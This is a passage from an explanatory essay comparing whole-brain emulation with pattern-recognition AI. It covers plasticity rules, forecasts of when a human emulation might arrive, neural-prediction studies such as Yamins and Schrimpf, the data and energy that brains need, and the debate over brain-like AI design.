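Δ*w* = −*A*₋*e*^(−*t*/*τ*) if the receiver fires first

where *t* is the time between the two spikes. If *A*₊ is 1% and *τ* is 20 milliseconds, a sender that fires 10 milliseconds early strengthens the synapse by about 0.6%. When two neurons fire independently, both orders are equally common, so the average change depends on *A*₊ − *A*₋. If the true value of *A*₋ is 1.05%, synapses between unrelated neurons slowly weaken. If a modeller measures it as 0.95%, they slowly strengthen, make their targets fire more, and can set off runaway activity. An error of only about 10% reverses the outcome.

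In real brains, the rules for changing synapses can differ between types of synapse and depend on dopamine, sleep, stress and the making of new proteins. A mouse's brain contains 500 to 850 different peptides, and researchers have working sensors for only about a dozen of the chemicals that adjust its circuits. The rules are also hard to observe. An electron microscope can image a synapse only after the animal is dead, so it can't show the same synapse before and after learning. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that researchers still largely can't track these structural changes reliably.

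A model without these rules could not learn anything lasting, but it might still be capable for a while. Henry Molaison, who lost parts of both temporal lobes in a 1953 operation for epilepsy, could hold a conversation and did well on intelligence tests, although he formed almost no new memories of facts or events. Released language models also have fixed weights, but their developers know how to train them further. The builders of an emulation would not know how to do this until someone worked out the rules.

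### When a human emulation might arrive

The most precise-looking forecast is also one of the most speculative. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 imaginary futures. In each one, a program randomly chose the level of detail that an emulation needs, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and how quickly computers, scanning and neuroscience improve. The emulation arrived when the last of the three was ready:

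arrival = latest of (computing, scanning, neuroscience)

The median date was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. All of them assume that emulation is possible, and 20% of the futures never produced an emulation because computing never became cheap enough. Earlier versions of the paper used different data on the price of computing and had a median of 2059. Fitting a different curve to the newer data gave 2115. Sandberg says plainly that the inputs were "the author's own guesses", though later writers sometimes treat 2064 as if experts had agreed on it. Computing was the last technology to be ready in 56% of the futures and scanning in only 8%, which looks doubtful now that data has turned out to be the greater problem.

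In October 2025, the combined estimate of 173 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073. Schons, drawing on trends and conversations with experts, expects convincing emulations of a fly or a young fish within three to eight years. If that works, a mouse might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons also estimates that a first human map alone would cost $100 billion at current equipment prices, so the human forecast depends on those prices falling. Schons doubts that AI will shorten the schedule much, because fixing, staining and imaging tissue take time however good the software is.

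| Forecast | First human emulation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 2014 | 2064 | One researcher's model |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 2073 | 173 forecasters |
| Schons, 2026 | Late 2040s, but possibly 20 to 50 years later | Trends and expert conversations |
| Memory survey, 2025 | About 2125 | 312 neuroscientists |

In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a brain research organisation in Seattle, also said that a human emulation was probably a few decades away. The institute was summarising the report from Schons's project, which one of its scientists co-authored, so its statement is not independent support for Schons. The neuroscientists' much later date deserves some weight, since most of them had no particular stake in emulation.

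Forecasts for general intelligence by any route are mostly earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing trends point to the 2030s. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Forecasters on Metaculus gave emulation a 1% chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence.

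In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts what kind of computer would first have subjective experience. The median estimates were 50% for a machine learning system and 15% for a brain simulation. The experts considered brain simulations more likely to be capable of experience in principle, at 88% compared with 70% for machine learning systems, but expected them to take longer. These answers concern experience, not intelligence. In a separate question, 89% of the experts thought that computers with subjective experience were unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence. The survey probably attracted people who already took digital minds seriously.

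### Emulation as insurance

If AI reaches general intelligence first, emulation won't be needed for that purpose. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) makes a case for working on it anyway. It starts from an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that AI developers are using up gains they can make only once. They have been raising their spending enormously, redesigning chips for AI and finding the easier improvements to their algorithms. Spending can't keep growing at that rate once a single computing cluster costs between $100 billion and $1 trillion. If general intelligence has not arrived by then, Koene argues, progress may depend on new ideas, which may have to come from the brain.

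The results of 2026 make a stall in AI progress look less likely than it did in 2024, but brain emulation could still be a worthwhile hedge against one. The strongest argument for starting early is that mapping and modelling brains takes decades, so people who waited for AI to stall would have nothing to fall back on for a long time. The early stages are also cheap compared with large AI clusters. Schons estimates that a serious attempt to emulate an animal with under a million neurons would cost about $100 million, a thousandth of the price of a $100 billion cluster, and fewer than 500 people now work directly on brain emulation.

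Emulation is only a partial hedge against a stall in AI progress, because it relies on pattern recognition to trace neurons. PATHFINDER would still work if AI stopped improving, but mapping a human brain requires much cheaper tracing than it offers. Investing $100 million would not produce a human-level machine, but it might show whether a complete map, good recordings and the right learning rules are enough to reproduce a fly or a fish. A clear failure would be a good reason not to spend billions on a mouse.

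## 2014 to 2026: What each route has taken from the other

Pattern recognition and whole-brain modelling have never been fully separate. Convolutional networks descend from the neocognitron, which copied an arrangement of cells in the cat's visual cortex, and brain mappers now use neural networks to trace neurons. Kurzweil expected both routes to lead to the same program, but two systems can produce similar results without working alike.

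### Replay and dopamine

The program that learned Atari games in 2013 stored recent frames and trained on random samples of them, a method called experience replay. When the developers switched off replay in a later version, the program's score at Breakout fell from 317 to 10.

Brains seem to do something similar. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that neurons in the rat hippocampus, which helps to form new memories, tended to fire together during sleep if they had fired together while the rat was exploring beforehand. A network that learns new material quickly can overwrite what it already knows, as McCloskey and Cohen had found. In 1995 McNaughton, James McClelland and Randall O'Reilly suggested that the hippocampus might reduce this forgetting by storing events quickly and replaying them mixed with older ones, so that the cortex can learn from them slowly.

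Hassabis and three colleagues wrote in 2017 that theories of this kind had directly inspired the use of replay in DeepMind's Atari program. But Long-Ji Lin had already used experience replay in 1992, for the practical reason that programs were learning from each experience once and then discarding it. Brain science probably gave DeepMind a good reason to revive an existing method.

Dopamine is a better example of a method that brains and machines share. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a way of learning to predict rewards, drawing partly on psychologists' theories of animal learning. It uses the reward-prediction error,

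*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

where *r* is the reward just received, *V*(*s*) is the future reward predicted a moment ago, *V*(*s*′) is the new prediction and *γ* is the discount on later rewards, as in the Atari program, which learned from the same kind of error.

Suppose a light always comes before a drop of juice worth 1, and *γ* is 1. At first the animal expects nothing, so the juice gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the animal expects the juice when it sees the light. Nothing predicts the light, so the error at the light is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the error at the juice is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

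Wolfram Schultz had recorded this pattern in monkeys' dopamine neurons. The neurons fired a burst when the monkeys received unexpected juice, switched to firing at the signal that predicted the juice, and paused if it failed to arrive. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described the match in 1997.

An experiment in 2013 supported a causal role for dopamine in learning. Rats that already know a tone predicts sugar learn little about a light that appears with the tone, because the sugar is no surprise. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues activated the rats' dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, and the rats then learned about the light. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues disputed the theory in 2022, arguing that dopamine instead helps an animal work back from a reward to its cause.

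Even if the standard theory is right, it explains only part of learning. The dopamine signal is roughly one number sent to many neurons, whereas backpropagation computes a separate correction for each weight.

Many of the largest advances in AI drew little on the study of the brain. Backpropagation comes from calculus, and transformers have in some uses replaced convolutional networks, whose design engineers took partly from research on the cat's visual cortex. In 2020 a Google team cut photographs into patches and gave them to a transformer as if they were words. The design taken from the visual cortex was most useful when data was scarce: the transformer did worse than convolutional networks when it trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, but matched or beat them after training on 300 million.

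### Predicting neurons from a network that recognises objects

Neuroscientists also began to use these networks as models of the brain. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, showed monkeys 5,760 pictures of objects such as faces, cars and chairs, in varied positions on unrelated backgrounds. They recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps the animal recognise objects. They gave the same pictures to a network and predicted each site's response as

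response = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + …

where the *u*'s are the activities of the network's units. They chose the *a*'s using some of the pictures and tested the predictions on others.

The first experiment tested thousands of small networks. Those that recognised objects better also tended to predict the neurons better. The correlation was 0.55 among designs picked at random and 0.78 among designs selected for recognising objects. Networks selected for recognising objects predicted the neurons as well as networks selected for predicting them.

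The team then built a larger network, using a separate set of pictures with different kinds of objects. It predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance at a typical site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Explainable variance is the part of a response that repeats when the animal sees the same picture again. The network's middle layers predicted responses in V4, an earlier stage of the visual system, well. A hypothetical model given every object's category did significantly worse than the network, so category labels alone can't account for the network's accuracy.

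Only the *a*'s came from the recordings, and the network had learned its features from object recognition. This suggests that the demands of a task can lead an artificial network and a brain to similar features.

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, applied the method to 43 language models and three sets of recordings from people. They divided each model's correlation with the recordings by a ceiling, an estimate of the best correlation that any model could reach despite the noise. The best model overall was GPT2-xl, a transformer:

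| People's task and recording method | Ceiling | GPT2-xl's share of the ceiling | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading passages in a scanner | 0.32 | Close to 100% | About 0.32 |
| Reading sentences, with electrodes on the brain | 0.17 | Close to 100% | About 0.17 |
| Listening to stories in a scanner | 0.20 | 32% | About 0.06 |

A score near 100% therefore sounds better than it is, because a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the recordings. Most of the rest was noise, or at least unpredictable from these data.

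Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.44, and no other language task showed this link. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is tuned for prediction. But networks with random weights also scored well above chance. The team attributed this to the networks' design, though the test may instead have been too easy. In 2024 a group that included Idan Blank, who had worked on the original study, reanalysed the same recordings and found that a sentence's length and its position in the passage accounted for the untrained model's success. Splitting neighbouring sentences between the fitting and test sets had also inflated the scores, because brain scans taken close together resemble each other.

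### Whether prediction shows a shared mechanism

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) objected more generally that a network that predicts the activity of neurons might have little in common with a brain. They compared this to a digital clock, which can predict the time on a mechanical clock perfectly even though the two work entirely differently.

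They supported this with an experiment in which researchers added small patches of pixels to photographs, at a different location for each category of object. A network trained on these pictures learned to rely on the patches and ignore the objects. The researchers then compared it with monkey neurons using a common method, which measures how differently each system responds to every pair of pictures and correlates the two sets of differences. For example, a monkey's neurons might respond similarly to cars and planes but very differently to faces. If the patches for cars and planes are close together and the patch for faces is far away, the network can show the same pattern without recognising any of the objects. With some arrangements of patches, it matched the monkey neurons as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did.

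The scores were also unreliable. One network scored 0.783 on one set of recordings from the first visual area of the cortex, which put it in the top ten, but 0.245 on another, which put it outside the top 110. Bowers and colleagues wanted researchers to change one thing at a time and see whether networks and people react alike. When a picture shows a cat's shape with an elephant's skin, people usually call it a cat, but many networks call it an elephant.

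Few of the replies defended the scores as proof of a shared mechanism. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, agreed that networks often miss known features of human vision, but recommended training them on tasks closer to those vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing skilled movements. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) blamed the data and learning algorithms. *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023) argued that many of the limitations would not last. Some evidence already supported this. In early 2023, Google's largest vision transformer classified 87% of such mixed pictures by shape, compared with 96% for people and 20% to 30% for most earlier networks.

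Bowers and colleagues were right that a model's good predictions do not establish that it shares a mechanism with the brain. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) give further evidence in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*. They trained networks directly on scans of four areas of the human visual system. One network processed pictures in successive stages, as the brain is usually thought to, and another had a separate branch for each area. Both predicted the scans accurately, so the scans could not show which arrangement the brain uses.

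Later results also weakened the idea that better AI would automatically produce better brain models. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared hundreds of vision networks. Networks predicted the responses of monkey neurons better as their accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, where the best networks explained about half of the variance in those responses. Above that accuracy, more accurate networks made worse predictions. EVA-02, a 2023 network that recognises objects better than people do, predicted the responses no better than a small network from 2019.

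The likely reason is that the newer networks rely on different visual features from the ones people use. People playing an online game had marked the parts of photographs that helped them recognise an object, whereas the most accurate networks relied more on backgrounds, textures and even watermarks. When Linsley's team trained networks to use the parts that people had marked, the networks predicted monkey neurons better. So training can make networks more like brains, but engineers who want only accuracy have no reason to train them that way. This is awkward for neuroscientists but helps the incremental argument, which does not require machines to see as people do.

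Other researchers have changed what the networks learn. *Top-down perceptual inference shaping the activity of early visual cortex* (Csikor, Meszéna and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learns without labels and, like the visual cortex, has connections from later stages back to earlier ones. It reproduced many experimental results from the first two visual areas, including the second area's sensitivity to texture. The network in *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction as a model of the mammalian dorsal visual* learned only to predict its next visual input, and it captured the responses of visual neurons better than the alternatives it was compared with. Both results make Hawkins's proposal that the cortex learns by prediction more plausible, though neither rules out other explanations.

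### Networks trained on recordings of brains

Developers who only want to predict a brain's activity can train a network on recordings of it. Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues did this for the mouse visual cortex in 2025. They recorded over 900 minutes of activity from eight mice watching clips of action films. Mice see little detail but respond strongly to movement, which these films have plenty of.

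Most of the network was shared by all the mice, and a small final part converted its output into predictions for each neuron. The network also received measurements of the mouse's eyes and running. For a new mouse, the team kept the shared part fixed and trained only the parts specific to that animal, which took much less data.

The network did well on a harder test, predicting responses to still pictures, moving dots and patterns of noise, which were unlike its training films. According to Stanford Medicine (2025), earlier models could handle only the type of image they had trained on. The team then applied the model to the MICrONS mouse. Researchers had also imaged this mouse's brain with electron microscopes. The Debrief reports that the model covered more than 70,000 of the mouse's neurons. The numbers describing how a neuron responded to films let the team predict its type, some features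 of its branches and which neurons it tended to connect to, although the network had not been trained on anatomy.

The mouse model does generalise, but it is still not an emulation, because its neurons are outputs that do not influence one another. Switching one off leaves the others unchanged, whereas silencing a neuron in Shiu's fly model changes the activity of the neurons it connects to. The mouse model is a learned mapping from films to neural activity, so it is pattern recognition applied to a brain. It also cannot learn from the films it is shown or act in response to them.

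Models of human brains have to rely on coarser data. The usual method, functional MRI, measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the neurons' activity by several seconds. In March 2026 Meta released TRIBE v2, a network that predicts these changes, and said it works for almost any sight or sound (*Introducing TRIBE v2*, 2026). Adeli (2026, *Noema*) went further and trained one transformer both to predict a brain's response to a picture and to fill in the activity of some regions from that of others. A user can alter the activity of one region and see what the network predicts for the rest.

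Adeli suggests using Noema to screen ideas about how brain regions interact. Noema reproduced the correlations between regions better than a simpler statistical model did. But as with Pearl's barometer, correlations do not show what would happen if someone altered a region. A proper test would stimulate a region in a living person, for example during brain surgery, and compare the results with Noema's predictions.

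Stanford University announced a much larger effort in November 2026. Its Digital Brain Project plans to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That is about 140 hours per person, compared with about half an hour in cbarbano's *Open-fMIND*, which gathered 322 public collections of scans totalling 6,044 hours from 11,379 people. Long recordings from the same people should make it easier to separate the features of one brain from those that brains share.

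The project will combine recordings from a powerful MRI scanner, which can locate brain activity to about a millimetre but is slow, and a helmet of magnetic sensors, which follows activity to the millisecond but is poor at locating it. Participants will first watch and listen to natural scenes, then remember and describe them. Later stages will add other mental abilities. Chan (2026) reported in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that, as of 11 November, the team was still waiting for ethical approval to recruit participants.

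Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) also hypothesises that a network that matches both kinds of recording, as well as people's behaviour, might predict brain activity in finer detail than either instrument can measure, perhaps rivalling electrodes inside the brain. This is difficult because a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons, and many different patterns of activity can produce the same average. If a scan gives an average activity of 0.5 for two neurons, both might be at 0.5, or one might be at 1 and the other at 0. The behavioural data would have to rule out most of the possible patterns, and the fly results are not encouraging. Even after training on the right task, Lappalainen's network predicted the activity of fly neurons badly if it lacked the cell-by-cell wiring.

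The project's stated aims are scientific and medical, and it could achieve them without solving this problem. Yamins, now one of its researchers, wants to find out where to intervene in a diseased brain to make it healthy. This requires correctly predicting the effects of interventions, but not emulating the brain.

### How much data and energy brains need

People who want to copy more from the brain usually start with how little data it needs to learn language. Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who run a contest for language models trained on small amounts of text, estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 1.4 tokens per word, that is nearly 11 trillion words, or 130,000 to 450,000 times as many as a child hears by that age.

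Children also see, hear and touch things. LeCun has pointed out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that about 2 million nerve fibres carry signals from the eyes. At about a byte a second each, these fibres have carried about 10¹⁴ bytes, slightly more than all of Llama 3's training text. This narrows the gap in raw data, but most of what the eyes send is repetitive. Children born blind also learn to speak well, so vision cannot be the main reason that children need so few words.

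Another possible explanation is that evolution could have supplied a good initial structure, useful goals and efficient learning rules, which supporters of brain-like design hope to find. Evolution is unlikely to have done all the training in advance, because the 405 billion weights of the largest Llama 3 take up about 810 billion bytes, over 1,000 times as many as Kurzweil counted in the whole human genome.

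Warstadt's contest suggests that part of the gap comes from careless use of data. In 2023 the best entries, trained on at most 100 million words, outscored models trained on trillions. The tests covered grammar and some language understanding. The best entries did well mainly because of improvements to the transformer. Many entrants instead imitated childhood by training on simple text first and harder text later, which mostly failed. However, the small models had far less knowledge of the world, and much of a big model's training goes on facts that no child learns.

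Whether a brain or a model uses less energy depends on what one counts. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years. Training the largest Llama 3 took 30.8 million chip-hours on chips rated at 700 watts, or about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, as much as about 6,000 brains use in those 20 years. But developers can copy a model once it is trained, whereas each person has to learn from the beginning. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in 43 seconds. A model may well use less energy to write a short piece than a person uses thinking about it. Reasoning models and agents that work for hours can use far more.

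An emulation would also be less energy-efficient than a brain. Schons estimated that a simple human model would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's largest chips. At roughly 1,400 watts each, they would draw 28 megawatts, as much as 1.4 million brains. A brain saves energy largely because its neurons are mostly inactive and its synapses both store information and help process it. An emulation on ordinary chips still has to move data between memory and processor, which uses energy.

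### For and against brain-like design

Overmann (2026) argues in *Creating Intelligence* for building these features into the machine from the start. In his design, neurons send only ones and zeros, and about 99% are silent at any moment. A small set of active neurons represents each piece of information. With 2,000 neurons, 20 of them active, there are about 4 × 10⁴⁷ possible sets, and two random ones share only 0.2 neurons on average. The memory can therefore normally recover a whole set from half of it. Learning switches on individual connections, using only information available at each connection, and can store an association after a single example.

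Such a rule would not have to carry precise errors through the whole network, as backpropagation does. It could also let a machine keep learning while in use, which released language models still cannot do. The memory is well suited to this, but there is little evidence yet for Overmann's larger claim that a small general intelligence on these lines is a realistic goal. His demonstrations include recognising handwritten digits, which LeCun's networks did in 1989. He also takes the algorithm's short length, about 50 lines of code, as strong evidence that the brain uses it, but many short algorithms have nothing to do with the brain.

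A more cautious approach keeps layered networks and replaces only the biologically doubtful part of backpropagation. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues sent errors backward through fixed random connections, so the backward pass did not need a copy of the forward weights. The network still learned, because the forward weights gradually aligned with the random ones. Two years later Sergey Bartunov, Lillicrap and colleagues found that this and similar methods did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet. Brain-like rules will be useful in practice only if they keep working as networks grow, and so far backpropagation has scaled much better.

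Ishikawa (2025), in *The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks*, argues that copying biology also copies its limits. Evolution shaped the brain for survival on little energy. People have poor working memory and predictable biases, and their nerve signals travel at no more than about 120 metres a second. A faithful copy would have the same memory and biases, although faster hardware could speed it up.

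Ishikawa also doubts that spiking saves much energy. A spiking neuron that fires zero to seven times can convey eight values, which an ordinary network can send as one three-bit number. The ordinary network handles that number once, while the spiking one may have to fetch the same weight from memory for every spike. In one comparison Ishikawa cites, spiking networks used less energy only if they ran for five to ten time steps and their neurons fired at less than 6.4% of opportunities. Overmann's neurons, active about 1% of the time, would fire rarely enough, but nobody has shown that a network with so little activity can match a large language model.

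Some of Ishikawa's evidence understates how well brains learn. He notes that a network reached 75.3% accuracy on ImageNet after 74.7 seconds of training, while people need months or years for comparable learning. But that run used about 2,000 graphics processors and went through more than a million labelled photographs many times, whereas a child can often recognise a new kind of animal after seeing one or two.

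His argument about inherited limits is strong against using a faithful emulation as a design for better AI, but much weaker against copying selected features, because an engineer can take a learning rule from the brain without taking its small working memory. In emails with Karnofsky, Marblestone distinguishes a shared learning rule from a shared computation. Every area of the cortex might learn in the same way and still end up doing something different, just as backpropagation produces both translation systems and Go programs. He thought the brain might use 20 or 30 basic processes, few enough for researchers to understand and pass on to engineers. If he is right, engineers could benefit from brain science long before anyone can emulate a brain.
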